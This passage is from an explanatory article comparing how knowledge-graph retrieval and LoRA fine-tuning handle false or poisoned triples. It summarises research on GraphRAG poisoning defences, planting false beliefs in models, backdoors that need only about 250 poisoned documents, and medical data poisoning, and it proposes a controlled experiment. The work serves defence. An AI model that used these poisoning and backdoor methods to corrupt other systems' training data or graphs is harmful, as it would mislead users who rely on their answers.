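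TruthfulRAG also assumes that the retrieved facts are right and the model is wrong. That suits a company whose graph is newer than its model, but it could make a poisoning attack more harmful. If a model has high confidence that people in Chile speak Spanish, a false path to Italian may raise its uncertainty, and TruthfulRAG would then select that path as a correction. One of the four test sets, FaithEval, gives models credit for following passages that contradict well-known facts. A system could instead use the rise in uncertainty to flag a conflict for a person to check, although Liu and colleagues did not test that use.

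### Trusting some sources more than others

For poisoned documents, the researchers behind GragPoison and KEPo tried a range of other defences, with mostly discouraging results:

| Defence | Effect on successful attacks | Why it helps little, or what it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the question | 0 to 3 points fewer | The false facts are still in the graph |
| Tell the model to ignore commands in retrieved text | 0.1 to 0.2 points fewer | The false text contains no commands |
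| Filter out text with suspicious patterns | 0.4 to 0.6 points fewer | The false text looks like ordinary prose |
| Let the model use its own knowledge | 1 to 6 points fewer | The model still favours the retrieved facts |
| Compare the reasoning in three answers | About 10% prevented on two question sets, none on cybersecurity | It needs three answers to every question |
| Label how trustworthy each source is | 43.5 points fewer | Someone must know which sources are doubtful |

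Liang and colleagues also tried to detect machine-written text by how predictable its words are. This worked hardly better than chance on text by GPT-4o. For text by Llama 3.1 8B, catching 80% of the false passages meant also flagging 60% of the genuine ones.

Trust labels were by far the most effective defence, but GragPoison still succeeded 45.7% of the time on MuSiQue, down from 89.2%. Liang and colleagues assigned the labels themselves, giving the poisoned text 3 out of 5 and everything else 5 out of 5. A real system would have to estimate those scores without knowing which text was false, so the attack would probably succeed more often.

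On a graph that people edit directly, the equivalent would be a record of who added each triple, when, and from what source. The retriever could pass this record to the model, or leave out triples from new accounts until someone has reviewed them. But review delays genuine updates, which loses part of retrieval's main advantage. A developer might therefore hold back only changes that contradict an existing triple, such as a second birthplace for Mara Voss, and let the rest through immediately.

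## What false facts do when a model is trained on them

Suppose someone edits one triple in the Orvik graph, changing (Tarn, located in, Norland) to (Tarn, located in, Sudmark). Sudmark is another country. If a developer then trains a model on the graph, the program that writes the training set will turn the false triple into a question, "In which country is Tarn?", with the answer "Sudmark". If that answer is a single token, training reduces

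loss = −log P(Sudmark | question).

The loss is 4.6 if the model gives "Sudmark" a probability of 1%, and 0.01 if it gives 99%. With the original graph, the losses would be the same for "Norland". The formula has no term for truth, so learning a false triple lowers the loss exactly as learning a true one does.

The model's earlier knowledge only affects where training starts. Each training step raises the answer's score in proportion to 1 − P(answer), so less probable answers get a larger increase. Adapters can therefore learn statements that contradict a model's original training, such as "Paris is in Italy", as Back and colleagues found with CounterFact. Facts about an invented town like Tarn don't contradict anything the model learned earlier.

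If the graph contains both the true triple and the false one, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the training set:

P(Sudmark | question) = false examples / (false examples + true examples).

When the training data contains conflicting versions of a fact, the model learns the more common one, whatever its source. With retrieval, the model would at least have both triples in its prompt and could report the conflict.

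A false fact also takes up very little of an adapter's capacity. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that adapters store about 2 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter. Picking one country out of 200 takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits, which about four parameters can store. A rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters. Linking the country to Tarn takes more bits, but still a negligible share of the adapter's capacity.

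### Random errors and a chosen one

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DrKGC*, tested how a system trained on a graph copes with random errors. The system predicts missing triples using Llama 3 8B with a rank-64 LoRA adapter and a retrieved subgraph that enters the model as vectors. The graph, WN18RR, has 86,835 training triples that link word meanings, for example a word to a more general one.

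When Xiao and colleagues replaced 20% of the training triples with random false ones, the share of test questions with the right answer in first place fell by 7.6%, which implies a drop from 65.4% with clean data to about 60%. Mean reciprocal rank fell by 7.9%, which implies a drop from 0.716 to about 0.66. This score averages 1/rank over the test questions, where rank is the position of the right answer in the system's list.

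That is a small loss for about 17,000 false triples, but how much of the robustness comes from the adapter is unclear, because the system also uses retrieval and a separate model to shortlist candidates. Random errors are also fairly easy for a model to tolerate because, unlike the true triples, they don't share patterns that it can learn.

The test also doesn't measure the harm from one chosen error well, because its questions cover only true triples that were left out of training. Suppose an adapter learns all 3,000 facts in a graph perfectly, including the false one about Tarn. Its accuracy would be 2,999/3,000, or 99.97%, yet everyone who asked about Tarn would get a wrong answer. If the developer took the answer key from the corrupted graph, "Sudmark" would count as correct and the adapter would score 100%.

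### Small amounts of poison in large training sets

Research on deliberate poisoning mostly concerns pre-training, the original training on a very large body of text. For *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular pre-training dataset. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the false material made up 0.001% of the data. Harmful responses to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

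*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes a similar pattern after direct edits to 1.1% of a model's weights inserted false biomedical facts. The false facts spread into the model's other output, but its performance on other biomedical tasks held up. A developer who relies on a general benchmark would probably miss either kind of damage.

Alber and colleagues also used biomedical knowledge graphs to screen the models' responses. Artsi and colleagues report that the screen caught 91.9% of the harmful ones, with an F1 of 85.7%, and that roughly one in five of its warnings was a false alarm. This works because the graph is independent of the poisoned text. If the falsehood came from the graph, the claim that Tarn is in Sudmark would pass the screen. After an editor corrects the graph, though, the same check could catch an old adapter that still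 answers "Sudmark".

For a fact with only one right answer, looking up the triple itself is a safer check than scoring a path between its entities. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker called FAITH that splits a response into claims, finds the shortest path in a medical graph between the two entities in each claim, and scores the path. Its scores agreed with clinicians' judgments considerably better than those of existing methods, although Zhou and colleagues caution that it needs a high-quality graph. A path can also connect two entities without supporting the claim about them. If the corrected Orvik graph records that Norland borders Sudmark, a short path leads from Tarn through Norland to Sudmark, and the false claim could get a positive score.

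Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. They pre-trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

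They found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

These attacks planted backdoors rather than false facts. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, such as switching to gibberish, that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, such as a certain phrase. Clean training does little to counteract a backdoor because the trigger hardly ever appears in clean text. A false fact may have to compete with true statements about the same subject, so 250 is not a threshold for false facts. The attacks still suggest that adding thousands of true triples about other places probably won't dilute a false one about Tarn.

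A training program can also turn one error into many false examples. If 40 people in the graph were born in Tarn, the false triple affects one direct question and 40 two-hop questions about countries of birth. With 11 wordings of each question, a single edit produces 41 × 11 = 451 false training examples.

### How firmly a trained model holds a false fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to plant 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Some were plausible recent events, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group, and others were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles and textbook passages. Slocum and colleagues then trained an adapter on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web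 pages.

For comparison, they put each false fact in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and used the most convincing of 20 versions. They also tried editing the model's weights directly, which worked poorly.

Trained and prompted models both applied the false facts in related tasks. For example, a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450 °F had to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. When told to distrust what they had been taught and reason from first principles, prompted models often dropped the false fact, while trained models mostly kept it. The trained models also kept the false facts through four rounds of argument with another model, except for some of the absurd ones. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference, but the test only went up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning.

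Slocum and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the internal states of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to distinguish true statements from false ones. The classifiers caught most of the planted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every invented event dated after the model's original training data ended. A false location for an obscure town would probably be just as hard to detect, since nothing else the model has learned would conflict with it.

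The apparent credibility of the documents made no clear difference to how well the model learned the false fact, whether they cited real institutions, invented ones or none. In GraphRAG, by contrast, labelling doubtful sources in the prompt was the most effective defence against poisoned documents. A training set made from triples usually contains no information about sources anyway.

Slocum and colleagues used about 20 million tokens of false text per fact, and the falsehoods usually took hold between 1 and 5 million. False facts might be less firmly established in an adapter trained on a graph, because it sees much less text about each one. The 451 examples about Tarn, at 40 tokens each and with ten passes, come to about 180,000 tokens. That is probably enough for the model to answer "Sudmark", since Pletenev and colleagues' adapters learned thousands of new facts with less training on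 each. It may not be enough for the model to work out consequences such as which currency the shops in Tarn accept. Slocum and colleagues found that training on paraphrases alone worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much less well for indirect ones.

### One false triple in both methods

Suppose someone makes the false edit about Tarn on 1 March. On 3 March a developer copies the graph and trains an adapter on it, and on 5 March an editor restores the true triple.

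| | Graph retrieval | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| When the false triple can enter | Any time from 1 to 5 March | Only when the developer copies the graph, on 3 March |
| Which questions it reaches | Those for which the retriever returns it | Those in the training set, and others the model answers by inference |
| How to trace it | Read the log of retrieved triples | Search the training set, if the developer kept it |
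| What remains after 5 March | Saved answers, if any | The false answer, until someone retrains or removes the adapter |

With retrieval, the false triple affects the answer to the question about the Orvik Lab director's country of birth because it is the last step on the path. It can also put Tarn in a list of Sudmark's towns and leave it out of a list of Norland's. These errors depend on the triple being in the prompt, so they stop once the graph is corrected.

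With LoRA, how far the error spreads depends on the training set. An adapter trained only on the sentence "Tarn is in Sudmark" may repeat it but fail to name Tarn when asked for towns in Sudmark, because of the reversal problem. The paraphrases, reversed questions and multi-hop questions that help a model use true facts would also help it use this false one. Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest that the error could also spread to towns with similar names, and a search for "Tarn" would not reveal those errors.

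To find the cause of a wrong answer, the developer would have to search the training examples for "Sudmark" and trace them back to the triple. That is easy if each example includes the identifier of its source triple, and an edit history would then show which account made the change. But the developer can't tell from the adapter whether the answer came from the graph or from the model's original training.

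Correcting the graph on 5 March does not change the adapter. The developer can remove the adapter and lose its other facts, train a new one on the corrected graph, or try unlearning, whose success is hard to verify. Further training on clean data is not a reliable fix. In Souly and colleagues' tests, it weakened a planted backdoor only slowly. Training on examples that contain "Norland" might work faster because they contradict the error directly.

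Adding retrieval to the old adapter helps only partly. The prompt would contain "Norland" while the adapter made "Sudmark" the more likely answer, and when Zheng and colleagues tested such conflicts, the model often did not follow the prompt.

### What a checked snapshot protects against

One advantage of training is that an attacker who can change the live graph, even for months, cannot affect a model that no longer reads it. If the developer had copied and checked the graph on 28 February, the edit of 1 March could not have affected the adapter. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that for deployed retrieval tools, tampering at the point of use is often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data. It describes malicious instructions hidden in retrieved text, but a live graph is open to false facts in the same way.

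Most of this protection comes from the check, not from the training. Suppose a false triple stays in the graph for d days at a random time, and the developer trains on an unchecked copy every T days, where T is longer than d. The chance that a copy includes the false triple is d/T, and if it does, the error lasts T days, until the next training run. The expected number of days with a wrong answer is therefore

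(d / T) × T = d,

the same as with retrieval. For the four-day error about Tarn and training every 90 days, retrieval gives wrong answers for four days. Training has a 4.4% chance of giving them for 90. An attacker who knew the date of the copy could do much better than random timing, while a developer who retrained as soon as an editor found the error would shorten the damage.

If the check catches a share c of false triples, the expected number falls to (1 − c) × d. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (Zhang, 2025) develops software for such checks. One method builds two views of the graph and gives a triple low confidence if its representation is inconsistent between them. Another also uses entities' attributes, which helps when the triples that would expose an error are missing. A plausible false location in a sparse part of the graph would still be hard for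 software to spot, so a person might need to check the most important facts.

Retrieval can also use a checked snapshot instead of the live graph. The developer would replace the snapshot after each review. New facts would then arrive late, as they do with training, but an editor could correct a mistake in the snapshot immediately, without retraining. Training keeps an advantage only where the snapshot itself is vulnerable to bad edits, for example because many people can change the database the retriever uses.

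### An experiment on one corrupted graph

We found no published experiment that gives the same corrupted graph to both retrieval and LoRA. Slocum and colleagues came closest by supplying the same false facts through prompts and through LoRA. But their prompts were persuasive instructions, not retrieved triples, and they never corrected the facts to see whether any effect of the false ones remained. Xiao and colleagues corrupted a graph, but their system combined training and retrieval.

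A suitable experiment could work like this:

1. Build an invented graph of about 3,000 triples, so that the model knows none of the facts beforehand. Make a second copy and replace 50 of its triples with plausible false ones.
2. Give each copy to the same model in two ways, through a retriever and through a LoRA adapter trained on questions about every triple. The clean copy shows how often each method gives the planted answers by chance.
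3. Ask every version the same questions about the 50 altered facts, including direct, reversed and multi-hop ones. Add questions about unaltered facts, some with similar names, to measure side effects. Take the answer key from the clean graph.
4. Restore the 50 true triples and ask everything again. Test the old adapter unchanged, then after brief training on the corrections, and then after full retraining.

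Two differences would summarise the results:

harm = rate of planted answers with the corrupted graph − rate with the clean graph

residue = rate of planted answers after correction − rate with the clean graph.

For retrieval, the residue should be about zero, because the weights never changed and the prompts would be the same as in the clean condition. It is harder to predict how much training it takes to bring LoRA's residue down to zero. It is also harder to predict which method will cause more harm, because the retriever may miss some of the false triples, and the adapter may fail to learn some of them or to use them in multi-hop questions.

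The researchers should repeat the test with false versions of well-known facts, which would conflict with what the model has already learned. They should also compare 50 scattered errors with 50 errors about the same few entities, since software that confuses two names produces clustered errors. Each adapter would need several training runs, because chance can affect a result based on only 50 altered facts.
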